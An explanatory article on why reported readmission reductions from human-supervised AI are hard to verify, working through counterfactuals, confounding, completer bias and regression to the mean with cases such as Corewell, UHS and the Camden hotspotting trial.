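# Why the reported benefits of human-supervised AI are hard to verify: the case of hospital readmissions

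## What is being claimed when supervised AI is said to cut readmissions

A hospital readmission is an unplanned return to hospital as an inpatient within a set time after discharge, usually 30 days. The earlier stay is called the index admission. Hospitals and software companies have reported that human-supervised AI lowers the readmission rate. These reports are hard to check, partly because it is hard to work out what the reported figures refer to.

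The best-known version of the measure belongs to Medicare, the US public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. According to *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, a page from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a return counts whatever the diagnosis, and whether the patient goes back to the same hospital or to another eligible one. If a patient goes home after pneumonia and comes back three weeks later with a broken hip, that counts as a readmission, though some planned returns do not. The Quality Reporting Center, which answers hospitals' questions about the programme, explains that an admission within 30 days of discharge from an index admission (the stay from which the 30 days are counted) cannot itself be an index admission for the same measure, except after bypass surgery.

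Hospitals care about their readmission rate because a quick return can mean that something went wrong at discharge, and because excess readmissions can cost them money. Since 2012, Medicare has cut payments by up to 3% for hospitals with excess readmissions. Health Policy Alternatives (2026), a consultancy, reports an estimate that 2,358 of 2,832 eligible hospitals will lose some of their Medicare payments in fiscal 2027, with an average loss of 0.48%.

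ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, reports that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024, a category that includes readmission risk scores. Of those hospitals, 82% had checked models for accuracy and 74% for bias. These checks evaluate a model's predictions, and a model can do well on both without preventing any readmissions.

### From a score to a phone call

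In the usual arrangement, software uses the records of current inpatients (diagnoses, test results, medicines, earlier admissions) to estimate each patient's probability of being readmitted within 30 days. It then lists everyone above a cut-off. A nurse or case manager reviews the list, removes people for whom extra help makes no sense, and perhaps adds a few the software missed. The patients on the final list get some combination of phone calls, home visits, early clinic appointments and a check of their medicines.

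Human oversight means that a reviewer checks the AI system's output and can accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. An override is a decision that departs from the AI's recommendation.

The last step can be substantial. *Overcoming challenges in real‐world evidence generation* describes a Mayo Clinic programme for adults with at least two chronic conditions and a high enough score on a conventional risk index. A nurse visited each patient at home once and then telephoned regularly for up to six months. If readmissions fall after a hospital sets up a programme like this, at least four things could have contributed: the score, the human review, the extra service, and the attention that a new project brings.

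The score does very little on its own. Po, Huang and colleagues (2026) built such a model from nearly 42,000 discharges. They point out in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge* that ranking patients by risk does not identify which of them a given service will help. For example, someone with advanced cancer may be very likely to return to hospital regardless of any phone call.

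The service can succeed or fail with no AI involved. Baecker, Meyers and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of a Transitional Care Program After Hospitalization for Heart Failure*, followed 26,128 patients in one Californian health system. Patients who got a home visit within two days, or a case manager's call within seven, did not have lower readmission rates. A clinic visit within a week was associated with a marginally lower risk, but the programme as a whole was not associated with any reduction. The study was observational, so it cannot rule out a benefit that was hidden because sicker patients were more likely to be readmitted anyway. But if a service doesn't help any patient avoid readmission, using AI to choose who receives it won't lower the readmission rate.

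Human review could make the result better or worse. A case manager may know that a patient already has a nurse at home and give the slot to someone else. She may also remove people who would have benefited.

Staff also tend to behave differently when they know someone is watching a number, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. *Improving comfort in people with dementia and pneumonia*, a trial in care homes, may be an example. Residents' discomfort eased throughout three and a half years of data collection, with the largest change at the start of the intervention phase. The investigators suggested that doctors were paying renewed attention, both in the homes that received the new guideline and in the control homes, which had only had an evaluation meeting. The usual size of the effect is unclear, and *Monitoring patient care through health facility exit interviews*, a study of malaria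 care in Tanzania, notes that rigorous evidence on it is limited. A hospital's six-month pilot may end before the extra attention fades, so any improvement it measures may not last.

### The programme effect and the oversight effect

Saying that something cut readmissions means that the same patients would have had more readmissions without it. What would have happened without it is called the counterfactual, and it is unobserved. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the British government's manual on evaluation, treats the counterfactual as the core principle of measuring impact. Evaluators estimate it using the outcomes of a group that did not get the intervention.

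Which counterfactual to use depends on the question, and for supervised AI there are two. Write $R$ for the readmission rate, so that a negative difference means fewer readmissions. The programme effect compares the whole package of AI, staff and services with usual care:

$$\text{programme effect} = R_{\text{package}} - R_{\text{usual care}}$$

The oversight effect compares the AI system with human oversight to the same system without it:

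$$\text{oversight effect} = R_{\text{AI with human}} - R_{\text{AI without human}}$$

Everything else, including the number of calls and visits on offer, has to stay the same in the second comparison.

In an invented hospital, the readmission rate is 9.0% with the package and would have been 9.5% with usual care, so the programme effect is minus half a percentage point. The reviewers' contribution depends on what the rate would have been if the software had booked the same number of visits without them. If it would have stayed at 9.0%, the reviewers added nothing. If it would have risen to 9.5%, the whole benefit depended on them. If it would have fallen to 8.7%, their overrides did harm, although the programme still looks like a success against usual care. The programme effect is the same in all three cases, so measuring it more precisely cannot establish the value of oversight.

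*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and Greiner, 2024) draws the same distinction for decisions in general, between a human alone, a human with AI, and AI alone. This distinction is harder to apply to readmission programmes because they usually introduce the AI along with new calls and visits, so the full package differs from usual care in more than the software.

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* describes an invented case in which patients with chronic lung disease wear a sensor, an AI system spots signs of deterioration, and their family doctor gets an alert and can contact them. The imagined evaluators compare these patients with similar ones at practices outside the pilot and find 10% fewer hospitalisations. This is a programme effect, produced jointly by the sensor, the model, the doctor and whatever the doctor did, and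 the design has no group in which the AI acted without a doctor. The guidance also tells evaluators to record exactly what "business as usual" consisted of. This matters for readmissions because a hospital that already telephones most of its frail patients has less to gain from a list of whom to telephone.

### What goes into an observed fall

Most reported figures are before–after comparisons, which compare this year's readmission rate with last year's, not with what this year's rate would have been without the supervised AI. The difference between the two years can be written as a simple sum of its possible components.

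$$\begin{aligned}\text{observed change} = {} & \text{true effect} + \text{background trend} \\ & + \text{regression to the mean} \\ & + \text{change in patient mix} \\ & + \text{change in measurement}\end{aligned}$$

The true effect here is the programme effect. The background trend is the change in the readmission rate that would have happened over the same months anyway, for example because of a mild flu season or an unrelated project on another ward. This trend is often favourable. *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions* (Chen, Hemming and colleagues, 2015) describes a "rising tide", in which evaluations of new services tend to take place when awareness of the problem is already high, so hospitals without the new service are improving too. Regression to the mean is the tendency of people or hospitals picked at an extreme moment to move back towards their usual level. It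 affects the measured change when a hospital starts its project after an unusually bad year.

Patient mix changes when patients in the second period are healthier or sicker than those in the first. Measurement changes when the hospital counts readmissions differently, for instance by leaving out returns to other hospitals, or when it keeps returning patients under observation instead of admitting them. The hospital bills observation as outpatient care, and Medicare's measure does not count it.

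Much of this is confounding, which occurs when something other than the intervention differs between the groups or periods compared and also affects the outcome. *Uncontrolled before-after studies*, an editorial policy statement from an emergency medicine journal, lists the common confounders as case mix, referral patterns, other elements of care and extra resources that come with the intervention.

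Suppose the invented hospital discharges 2,000 patients a year. In the year before the AI project, 12% were readmitted within 30 days, and in the year after, 9% were. The hospital could easily publicize this as a success for the project. Here is one way the three-point drop could break down.

| Term | Change in rate (points) | Readmissions | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | −0.5 | −10 | Calls and visits kept some patients well |
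| Background trend | −0.9 | −18 | Rates fell across the region |
| Regression to the mean | −0.7 | −14 | The year before had been unusually bad |
| Patient mix | −0.5 | −10 | A new clinic took over some of the sickest patients |
| Measurement | −0.4 | −8 | More returning patients stayed under observation |
| Observed change | −3.0 | −60 | 240 readmissions became 180 |

The hospital's readmission rate fell from 12% to 9%, which meant 60 fewer readmissions, but the programme accounted for only ten of those. If it had caused the whole fall, it would have prevented one readmission for every 33 patients discharged, but it actually prevented one for every 200. The two rates alone are equally compatible with the programme having caused all of the fall or none of it. Other changes can also hide a benefit. If a hospital's patients were getting sicker, its readmission rate might stay flat even though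 the programme was helping, and the hospital might wrongly scrap it.

### Percentage points and per cent

A fall in the readmission rate from 12% to 9% is a reduction of three percentage points, or a relative reduction of 25%. Both figures are correct, but the relative one sounds larger and means little without the starting rate. A 25% reduction from 4% is one percentage point.

An older programme without AI shows how much the reported benefit depends on how a reduction is expressed and what it is compared with. *Evaluation of a modified community based care transitions model to reduce costs* (2013) reported that 6 of 149 enrolled patients (4%) were readmitted within 30 days, against a baseline of 15% at the two hospitals involved. The evaluators reported this 11-point drop as a 73% reduction. Compared with the 30 readmissions implied by a national average, it was an 80% reduction. The programme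 had also excluded everyone who received home care, and the evaluators acknowledged that this may have skewed the sample towards more stable patients. Some of the 11-point drop is therefore probably due to patient mix, but nobody can say how much.

Relative figures are also common in the AI literature. The scoping review *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* found nine studies that reported on rehospitalisation. Its examples include a 21% lower adjusted rate with one commercial tool and a 25% fall in inpatient visits with a nurse-coordinated alert system. Alongside these, it lists a prediction study in which 28.4% of patients died or returned to hospital within 90 days, but that figure describes how ill the patients were rather than the effect of any intervention.

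### Difference-in-differences

The most common repair for background trend is to find a comparison group that lived through the same period without the intervention. Dimick and Ryan (2014), in *Methods for Evaluating Changes in Health Care Policy*, write the calculation as

$$(B_2 - B_1) - (A_2 - A_1)$$

where $B$ is the group with the new policy, $A$ is the group without it, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after. This is difference-in-differences. If a neighbour of the invented hospital went from 11.0% to 10.1% over the same two years, the estimate is $(9.0 - 12.0) - (10.1 - 11.0) = -2.1$ points. The regional trend has gone. The bad starting year, the departed patients and the observation stays are all still in there, because the neighbour did not share them, and the estimate remains four times the true effect.

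Subtracting the background trend can remove an apparent benefit altogether. Dimick and Ryan discuss two studies of the 2011 limits on American trainee doctors' working hours, both of which used non-teaching hospitals for comparison and counted readmissions among their outcomes. Outcomes were improving slightly in the background, and once the researchers allowed for that, they detected no association between the reform and the outcomes in either direction.

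The method assumes that, without the intervention, both groups would have followed parallel trends. Researchers usually check whether the trends were parallel before the intervention. *Nothing to See Here?* (2018) explains that this check can support the assumption but not prove it, because the assumption is about what would have happened later without the intervention. Dimick and Ryan add that later shocks must affect both groups equally, and that the intervention must not spill over into the comparison group, as it would if the neighbouring hospital copied the new discharge calls.

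### Which terms each kind of evidence removes

A hospital's announcement, or a plain before–after study, normally removes none of the four unwanted terms. The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* ranks such designs lowest for confidence in attributing a change to a policy, particularly when there is only one data point before the change and one after. *Uncontrolled before-after studies* describes how data of this type once suggested that clot-dissolving drugs could save lives in cardiac arrest, but randomised data later showed no fall in deaths and more bleeding in the brain.

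National claims data cover far more patients and let researchers apply risk adjustment, which corrects the rate for how ill patients were according to their records. This reduces the patient-mix term, provided that hospitals don't change how they record illness. Difference-in-differences removes the background trend and any change in measurement that both groups share. Regression discontinuity compares patients just above and just below the cut-off risk score that decides who gets help. These two groups should be similarly ill and have similarly extreme scores, and they are observed over the same months, so all four terms should largely cancel. The result applies only to patients near the cut-off.

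Random assignment removes all four on average for everyone in the trial, as long as staff count returns the same way in both arms. Chance can still affect the result. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial would need about 53,000 patients in each arm to have an 80% probability of detecting a fall from 9.5% to 9.0%, so a smaller trial with a null result may have missed an effect of that size. A trial of any size that assigns patients to either the package or usual care measures only the programme effect. Measuring the oversight effect requires comparing groups in which the human's role differs.

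## Announcements by hospitals and vendors: figures without a fair comparison

Universal Health Services, a large American hospital chain, uses an AI voice agent made by Hippocratic AI to telephone patients after they go home. The agent goes over discharge and medication instructions, asks about new or worsening symptoms and answers questions. It can also message a nurse, who calls the patient back. When Universal Health Services (2025) announced the service, it reported an average patient rating of 9.0 out of 10 but no readmission figure. A spokesperson quoted by Healthcare Dive said that the chain would expand the service because patients had received it well.

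A readmission figure appeared later, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Breaking the discharge bottleneck*. Mike Nelson, a senior vice president at UHS, said that about 40% of patients answer the call and 30% complete it. Those who complete it have "about a 5% lower readmission rate" than those who don't.

It's unclear whether this 5% is relative or in percentage points. If 12.5% of the other patients return to hospital, a relative reduction of 5% would put the completers at 11.9%, while a reduction of five points would put them at 7.5%. The rest of the article doesn't clarify this, as it reports "about a 1 percentage point reduction" at another hospital system and then "another 0.9% reduction", which may not be in the same unit.

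The bigger problem is that Nelson compared the 30% who finished the call with the 70% who didn't, most of whom never picked up the phone.

### How a useless call can look effective

Patients who are confused, breathless or hard of hearing are less likely to finish an automated call, and they may also be more likely to return to hospital, whatever the agent would have told them. Someone who asks for a nurse halfway through may be having the kind of trouble that leads to a readmission, and it isn't clear whether UHS counts that call as complete.

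Timing can also make a useless follow-up call look effective, because a patient who is back in hospital on the second day can't complete a call at home on the third. Suppose a hospital discharges 2,000 patients who are all equally likely to return, and 220 of them do so within 30 days, 30 of them before the call. If 600 of the other 1,970 complete the call, and it has no effect, about 9.6% of the completers will return, against 11.6% of everyone else. The completers' rate is 17% lower in relative terms.

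Now suppose that nobody is readmitted before the call, but the patients differ in risk. Of the 2,000, 1,200 are fairly stable and have a 5% chance of readmission, while 800 are frail and have a 20% chance. The call again has no effect on readmission, but stable patients complete it more often.

| | Steady patients | Frail patients | Readmissions | Readmission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the call | 500 | 100 | 45 | 7.5% |
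| Did not complete it | 700 | 700 | 175 | 12.5% |
| Everyone | 1,200 | 800 | 220 | 11.0% |

The completers' rate is five points lower, but the hospital would have had the same 220 readmissions without the calls. If Nelson's 5% is relative, a much smaller imbalance could produce it, such as 31% of the steady patients and 28% of the frail ones finishing the call.

A fairer comparison would be between all the patients the agent tried to call, including those who didn't answer, and similar patients it never tried to call. In a randomised trial, this is called intention-to-treat analysis.

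### The men who took their placebo

The Coronary Drug Project, a trial of cholesterol-lowering drugs in men who had survived a heart attack, is the classic demonstration of this problem. The James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* gives the figures, published in 1980. Over five years, 18.2% of the men assigned to the drug clofibrate died, against 19.4% of those assigned to placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant. But among the men assigned to clofibrate, 15.0% of those who took at least 80% of their pills died, against 24.6% of those who took fewer. A reader who saw only the last two figures might conclude that clofibrate works if people take it.

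The placebo group had the same pattern. Of the men who faithfully took their placebo, 15.1% died, against 28.2% of those who didn't. The gap barely changed when the investigators adjusted for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial. In a later aspirin trial, 5.1% of the men and women who reliably took their placebo died, against 22.0% of those who didn't.

Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, showed that researchers had long been too pessimistic in taking this to mean that no adjustment could make such groups comparable. They reanalysed data on the 2,787 men in the placebo group, adjusting for changes in each man's health and habits between four-monthly visits. In their main analysis, the gap in deaths shrank to about zero, though with a wide margin of error (from 12 points in one direction to 13 in the other).

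A comparison of completers with non-completers can sometimes be corrected, but only with detailed data on why people stop. For UHS, that would probably mean knowing how each patient was doing on the day of the call, including those who never answered. Finishing one phone call requires much less persistence than taking pills for five years, so the gap between completers and non-completers may be smaller at UHS than in the trial. The trial therefore indicates the likely direction of the bias at UHS, but not its size.

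### Linea and the national average

Linea, which sells an AI-based programme for heart failure patients, compares its patients with the whole country. Pennic (2025), in *Linea Expands AI-Powered Heart Failure Care Solution to Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, repeats the company's claim of a 90-day readmission rate "under 25%", against a national average of 40%. The headline describes this as a 50% reduction, but a fall from 40% to 25% is a 37.5% reduction, and a 50% reduction would require a rate of 20%. Either Linea's rate was well under 25% or the 50% came from some other comparison.

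Linea's patients also aren't representative of patients nationally. They belong to accountable care organisations, which are groups of doctors and hospitals that share in the savings when their patients' care costs less. These organisations therefore already have a reason to prevent readmissions. Linea charges them only for patients who choose to enrol, while the national average includes people who would have declined or were too ill to take part.

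Which national average a company picks also matters. In a joint presentation, *Reducing Readmissions Using AI, Predictive Analytics and Interdisciplinary Teams* (Kumar, Menn and colleagues, 2022), two hospitals used different benchmarks for 30-day readmissions after heart failure. Houston Methodist cited a Medicare average of 21.9%, while Rush University Medical Center in Chicago cited national rates between about 17% and 18.6%. One of Rush's own rates, 19.4%, was worse than the national figure beside it but better than the Medicare average Houston Methodist cited.

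### Corewell's 200 avoided readmissions

Corewell Health (2023), a hospital system in Michigan, announced that predictive analytics had kept 200 patients from being readmitted over 20 months and saved $5 million. That comes to $25,000 per avoided readmission. The announcement refers to an article by Corewell staff in the journal *NEJM Catalyst*. Corewell does not explain how it arrived at the figure of 200 in the announcement or in a longer account it submitted for an award, *Reducing Readmission Risk Through Whole-Person Design* (2024).

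The longer account contains the figures probably used to calculate the 200. Corewell gave high-risk patients a month of support from a nurse, a social worker and a community health worker, and reported a readmission rate of 7%, against 23% for high-risk patients without the programme. A gap of 16 percentage points across 1,250 patients gives 200 avoided readmissions. The programme was roughly that large (one of its two patient groups had 816 "graduates" by September 2022), so Corewell may well have calculated the figure this way. If it did, the 200 is correct only if the programme's patients would otherwise have been readmitted at a rate of 23%.

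There are good reasons to doubt that they would have. About 75% of eligible patients enrolled, and about 80% of those graduated. According to Kumar and colleagues, the 7% was the rate among graduates. *Showing Up for the Whole Person* (2023), a page from Epic, whose software Corewell used, likewise compares patients who completed the programme with all high-risk patients, and describes the completers as "nearly 70% less likely" to return. UHS made the same kind of comparison, but with a less strict test for counting as a completer.

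If 100 patients enroll and 80 graduate, a 7% readmission rate among graduates means that five or six of them return to hospital. The 20 who left early may all have returned, or none, or some, so the rate for everyone who enrolled could be anywhere from about 6% to 26%, a range that includes the 23% baseline.

Corewell Health also describes graduation as finishing the month without a readmission. It can't have applied that rule strictly, since some graduates were readmitted. If it had, "more than 80%" of enrolled patients would have avoided readmission during the month, compared with 77% of high-risk patients at baseline. That would be a much less impressive result, although some of the remaining patients may have dropped out for reasons other than readmission.

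The patient mix also changed in April 2022, when Corewell moved some patients, including people in active cancer treatment, back to its ordinary follow-up of a single phone call. From May to September the programme's readmission rate was below 5%. Cancer patients are often readmitted, so moving them out may explain part of that fall, but Corewell kept using 23% as the baseline.

Corewell also reports that the programme cut the "overall readmissions rate" by 50%, which is hard to reconcile with its own figures. The high-risk group accounted for only 30% of all readmissions, so preventing every readmission in that group would have cut the hospital-wide rate by 30%. Perhaps "overall" refers to some smaller group.

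Seven or eight contacts in a month is a lot of help. The programme may still have kept many people out of hospital, but it is impossible to tell how many from the published figures.

### Claims that credit the human reviewer

Corewell's programme included human oversight by requiring a nurse to confirm or change each patient's AI risk score before the rest of the team could see it. This took about 30 seconds, and nurses changed up to 10% of scores. Corewell Health introduced the check because clinicians had distrusted fully automated scores, and it reports that the check helped the tool gain acceptance. That is a benefit, but it isn't evidence that the nurses' changes prevented readmissions. For the patients whose scores were changed, Corewell could have checked whether the original or the revised score was the better predictor. That would have tested only the nurses' judgement of risk, since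 the effect of oversight also depends on what happened to patients as a result of the changes.

Evidence that doctors accept an AI tool is easily mistaken for evidence that it helps. In a pilot described by Stanford University (2026), doctors could use or ignore AI-drafted summaries of hospital stays, and the researchers were surprised by how readily the doctors used them. That is a reasonable sign that the drafts were convenient, but it can't show whether the doctors caught the errors in them.

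Pieces Technologies (2023), a Dallas company whose software also summarises patients' records, announced a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1% and listed "human-in-the-loop supervision" among the reasons. (A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that an AI model generates.) As support, it quoted a hospital executive who pointed to the low percentage of edits that clinicians had made. But clinicians make few edits both when the summaries are good and when they don't read them closely. The company gave no error rate for the same software without human review, so readers couldn't tell what the reviewers had contributed.

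By 2024 Pieces was advertising a rate of severe hallucinations below 1 in 100,000. The Texas Attorney General (2024) investigated and, in a press release about the resulting settlement, described the company's figures as "likely inaccurate" and said they may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product.

Pieces denied this, telling Fierce Healthcare that the press release misrepresented the agreement, which included no financial penalty and no admission of wrongdoing (*Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*). The attorney general's office did not answer when Healthcare Dive asked how it had investigated, and the press release gives no corrected error rate. The case therefore shows that a regulator doubted the claim, but not how often the software made severe errors.

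The company's description of its checks suggests one way the rate could be too low. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the system picks summaries at random, a second AI flags any that may contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviews the flagged ones. If the advertised rate counted only the errors that physicians confirmed, it left out every error that the second AI missed. If that AI missed nine in ten errors, the published rate would be a tenth of the true one, however careful the physicians were. Physicians could detect such misses by reading a random sample of the unflagged summaries.

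The settlement requires Pieces to disclose what its accuracy figures mean and how it calculated them whenever it advertises them. A similar rule for readmission claims would have required UHS to specify the unit of its 5% figure and Corewell to show where its figure of 200 came from.

### What these figures are good for

Hospitals mostly produce such figures for their own managers, who need something quick and cheap. Some decisions don't require a causal estimate. Becker's Hospital Review reports that post-discharge calls by staff cost about $375,000 for 14 UHS hospitals and that the AI agent costs about the same. Nelson expects a net gain when the agent covers all 29 hospitals. One patient talked to it for more than an hour, which would otherwise have taken an hour of a nurse's time. UHS could reasonably keep the agent for these reasons even if it prevents no readmissions.

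An encouraging figure can also justify a proper test. UHS is well placed to run one because software places the calls and could skip a random half of the patients. The number of patients needed depends on whether Nelson meant five percentage points or a relative 5%. Suppose 11% of patients are readmitted without the call, 30% of those called complete it, and only they benefit. If the call lowers their readmission rate by five points, the trial would need about 6,400 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If it lowers their rate by a relative 5%, the rate for everyone called would fall by less than 0.2 points, and the trial would need about 560,000 patients in each arm, which is probably out of reach.

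Other researchers have run this kind of test on a digital follow-up programme for discharged patients. *Scaling Care Coordination Through Digital Engagement* (2024) reports a stepped-wedge trial, in which different groups switch to a new service at different times. The investigators found no impact on readmissions, either overall or among the patients who had activated the programme. They still considered it worthwhile because it gave low-risk patients a follow-up service they hadn't had before.

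## Patients chosen at their worst: the Camden trial

A hospital can compare each patient's admissions before and after joining a programme, instead of comparing people who finish it with people who don't. The patient's age, illnesses and home are much the same in both periods. But programmes often enrol people during or just after an unusually bad spell, and many bad spells end whether or not anyone helps, so admissions can fall even if the programme has no effect.

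### Why a better half-year tends to follow a bad one

How often someone goes into hospital in any six months depends partly on their usual level, which reflects their illnesses and circumstances, and partly on chance, such as a fall on an icy step or a bad chest infection. *Implementation Science Workshop*, which discusses a clinic programme for very frequent hospital users, explains that when a measurement is extreme, the chance part was probably extreme too, and is unlikely to be as extreme the next time.

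Suppose a town has 10,000 people. In any half-year, 9,000 of them each have a 10% chance of going into hospital at least once, and the other 1,000, who are frail, each have a 60% chance. These probabilities never change. Between January and June, 900 of the healthier people and 600 of the frail ones go into hospital, and a new programme enrols all 1,500. The programme has no effect. Between July and December, 90 of its healthier members and 360 of its frail ones go into hospital, so the share of members with an admission falls from 100% to 30%. The hospital is as busy as before, because 1,050 people outside the programme also go in, which brings the total back to 1,500.

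This is regression to the mean. Finkelstein (2020), in *Did a high-profile program really slash hospital spending?*, traces the idea to Francis Galton, who noticed in the 19th century that tall parents often had children shorter than themselves, and short parents taller ones. The usual formula is

$$\text{expected later value} = \mu + \rho\,(x - \mu)$$

where $x$ is the patient's earlier value, $\mu$ is the average for everyone, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two periods. The correlation is 1 if the earlier values predict the later ones perfectly and 0 if they are no guide at all. The formula assumes that the average and the spread stay the same.

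Suppose the average is 0.5 admissions per half-year and the correlation is 0.4. A patient who has just had three admissions is 2.5 above the average, so the best guess for the next half-year is $0.5 + 0.4 \times 2.5 = 1.5$. That is half as many admissions, without any treatment. If the correlation were 0.9, the best guess would be 2.75, and there would be little improvement to mistake for a success. (In the invented town the correlation is about 0.176, and the formula gives $15 + 0.176 \times 85 = 30$ per cent, as it should.)

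Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, tested the arithmetic on simulated medical costs averaging $5,000 per person. The costliest fifth of people cost $945 less at the second measurement when the correlation between measurements was 0.5, and $1,417 less when it was 0.25. The formula can underestimate regression to the mean in real data, because a few patients usually account for much of the spending. For 34 people with poor physical health scores who had received no intervention, it predicted an average improvement of 3.4 points, but the actual improvement was 8.3.

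Linden also gives figures from a health plan that had no programme for chronic illness at the time. Among members with coronary artery disease, heart failure or chronic lung disease, average costs for the most expensive fifth fell from between $20,000 and $27,000 in one year to between $7,000 and $10,000 in the next. Average costs for the least expensive fifth, who had cost less than $300 each, rose to between $4,700 and $8,000.

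Most very frequent hospital users don't stay that way for long. In *For Many Patients Who Use Large Amounts Of Health Care Services*, Johnson, Rinehart and colleagues (2015) followed 1,682 patients of Denver Health, a public health system in Colorado. Each had stayed in hospital at least three times in the previous year, or at least twice if they also had a serious mental illness. Only 28% still met that definition a year later, although the number of such patients hardly changed, because others took their places. Charges per person fell by 44%, from $113,522 to $63,434. Part of the fall came from patients who died (156 of them in the first year) or went elsewhere for care, so regression to the mean doesn't explain all of it. But a programme that had enrolled these patients and compared their charges before and after could have reported a 44% saving even if it had no effect.

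### The trial

The Camden Coalition works in Camden, New Jersey, one of the poorest cities in the United States. It became famous for hotspotting, which meant using daily data from local hospitals to find people who kept being admitted, and sending a team of nurses, social workers and community health workers to help them after they went home. Staff searched the data for patients who met a list of criteria, without using an AI system. The *New Yorker* profiled the programme in 2011, its founder Jeffrey Brenner won a MacArthur "genius grant", and the federal government funded versions of it in other cities. The evidence for hotspotting was thin, consisting of a before–after study of 36 patients and a later comparison of 149 patients in four other places with similar people outside the programme.

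The Coalition then agreed to a randomised trial, which was unusual for an organisation with so much to lose. In *Health Care Hotspotting*, Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020) report randomly assigning 800 hospital patients to the programme or to usual care between June 2014 and September 2017. Each patient had already been in hospital at least once in the previous six months and had at least two chronic conditions, as well as at least two further difficulties from a list that included homelessness, drug use, mental illness and a lack of social support. People like this made up less than 0.5% of Camden's population but accounted for 11% of its hospital spending.

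Patients agreed to take part before they knew which group they would be in, and the researchers analysed everyone in their assigned group. Corewell produced its figures without either safeguard, using patients who had graduated from its programme.

The programme group got a lot of help. On average, staff visited each patient at home 7.6 times, phoned them 8.8 times and went with them to 2.5 medical appointments. Half the patients stayed in the programme for more than three months.

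Within 180 days of discharge, 62.3% of the programme group and 61.7% of the control group had returned to hospital. After adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and earlier admissions, the programme group's rate was 0.82 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval −5.97 to 7.61). The researchers also detected no effect on the number of readmissions, days in hospital, hospital charges or deaths. The only clear gain was a 4.6-percentage-point increase in the share of patients receiving food assistance.

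These results show only the effect of the programme. Recruiters checked the 1,520 patients whom staff had picked from the data and rejected 78 as ineligible, but they did this before the random assignment, so both groups had passed the same check.

### Down 38 points, or up 29

Finkelstein and colleagues also worked out what a before–after study of the programme group would have shown. The share of patients with a hospital admission was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before. The share fell by a similar amount in the control group.

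The fall from 100% to 62% can be correctly described as either 38 percentage points or 38 per cent, because the starting share was about 100%. Patients had to have had an admission in the previous six months to join the trial, so the share could not go up.

Average admissions per patient fell by only 12% in the programme group, from 1.72 in the six months before to 1.52 in the six months after. In the control group they fell by 13%, from 1.78 to 1.54. It would therefore be wrong to describe the 38% as a fall in the number of admissions, though Finkelstein wrote in her article for general readers that participants "visited the hospital about 40% less". These averages leave out the stay during which each patient enrolled. If that stay counts as part of "before", the fall becomes 44% in the programme group and 45% in the control group. An evaluator without a control group could have reported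 any of these figures as the programme's achievement.

The choice of "before" period matters even more. The share of patients with an admission was 29 percentage points higher than in the period from 12 to 18 months before the programme, which implies that only about a third had been in hospital during that earlier period.

| Comparison with the programme group's 62% | Share with an admission | Apparent effect of the programme |
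|---|---|---|
| Same patients, last six months before enrolment | about 100% | 38 points lower |
| Same patients, 12 to 18 months before | about 33% | 29 points higher |
| Control group, six months after discharge | 62% | about 1 point higher, not significant |

Admissions rose sharply in the six months before enrolment and fell rapidly afterwards, but not to their earlier level. Across both groups, patients averaged 0.74 admissions in the period from seven to twelve months before enrolment, about half as many as in the six months after it. Many of them had probably become sicker, so their usual level of admissions had risen. Using that earlier period as the baseline, instead of the six months just before enrolment, would therefore also have been misleading, because it would have made the programme look harmful.

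Finkelstein attributes the programme group's improvement to regression to the mean. That probably explains most of it, but the trial can't separate this effect from other changes in Camden. Other organisations were starting care programmes at the time, and the Coalition was leading a citywide campaign to get patients to a primary care doctor within a week of discharge. These may have helped the control group too. The comparison between the two groups is still fair, but it measures what the programme added to usual care, which was changing during the trial.

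### Why risk scores invite the same mistake

An AI model that predicts readmissions uses signs such as recent admissions, abnormal test results and new medicines, many of which are temporary. The patients at the top of its list will therefore include many who are at a low point, and their next six months will tend to be better than their last six. A more accurate model doesn't remove the problem, because the mistake is assuming that patients would have continued as before without the intervention.

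A good forecast can help here. In the invented town, a well-calibrated model would have predicted that 30% of the programme's members would go into hospital in the second half of the year. Compared with that forecast, the useless programme would have shown no benefit. This works only if the forecast is accurate for the patients in the programme, and sales material uses it much less often than a simple before-and-after comparison.

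Langer, Shaw and Glover (2026), in *Digital health tools and point solutions*, describe a vendor that enrols people who had a heart attack in the past year and then reports that they cost less. Their costs would be expected to fall anyway, because the expensive hospital stay is over and many of them have had surgery or a stent and are taking medication. The example is hypothetical, but the paper bases its examples on real cases. Linden writes that disease management companies have long argued for evaluation without a control group even though they knew regression to the mean would make their results look better. Hospitals also use this before-and-after design. *High Utilizer Care Plan Project*, which covers a programme that ran until July 2025, compares frequent users' costs and visits in the six months before they got an individual care plan with those in the six months after.

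Regression to the mean stops being a problem when a programme selects patients on something that doesn't fluctuate, such as being over 80 or having a permanent disability. Thirty of the Denver patients depended on emergency dialysis in hospital. They averaged 33.9 admissions in the year before the researchers identified them and 36.4 in the year after. Their need for dialysis was lasting, and Medicaid's rules kept them from getting it as outpatients. If a new service had halved their admissions, regression to the mean would have been a poor explanation for the drop.

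Most selection falls somewhere in between. Linden suggests choosing patients on the average of several past measurements, so that good and bad luck partly cancel. With $n$ measurements, the correlation in the formula gives way to

$$\frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)/n}$$

With a correlation of 0.4 and four half-years of data, this comes to 0.73. A patient who has averaged three admissions over four half-years can expect about 2.3 in the next one, compared with 1.5 for the patient who had three in a single half-year. The calculation assumes that the patient's usual rate of admission stayed the same for two years, which doesn't seem to have been true in Camden. Choosing patients by their two-year average also changes who gets help, since someone who has just become seriously ill won't yet have a high average.

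### Was it a fair test of the programme?

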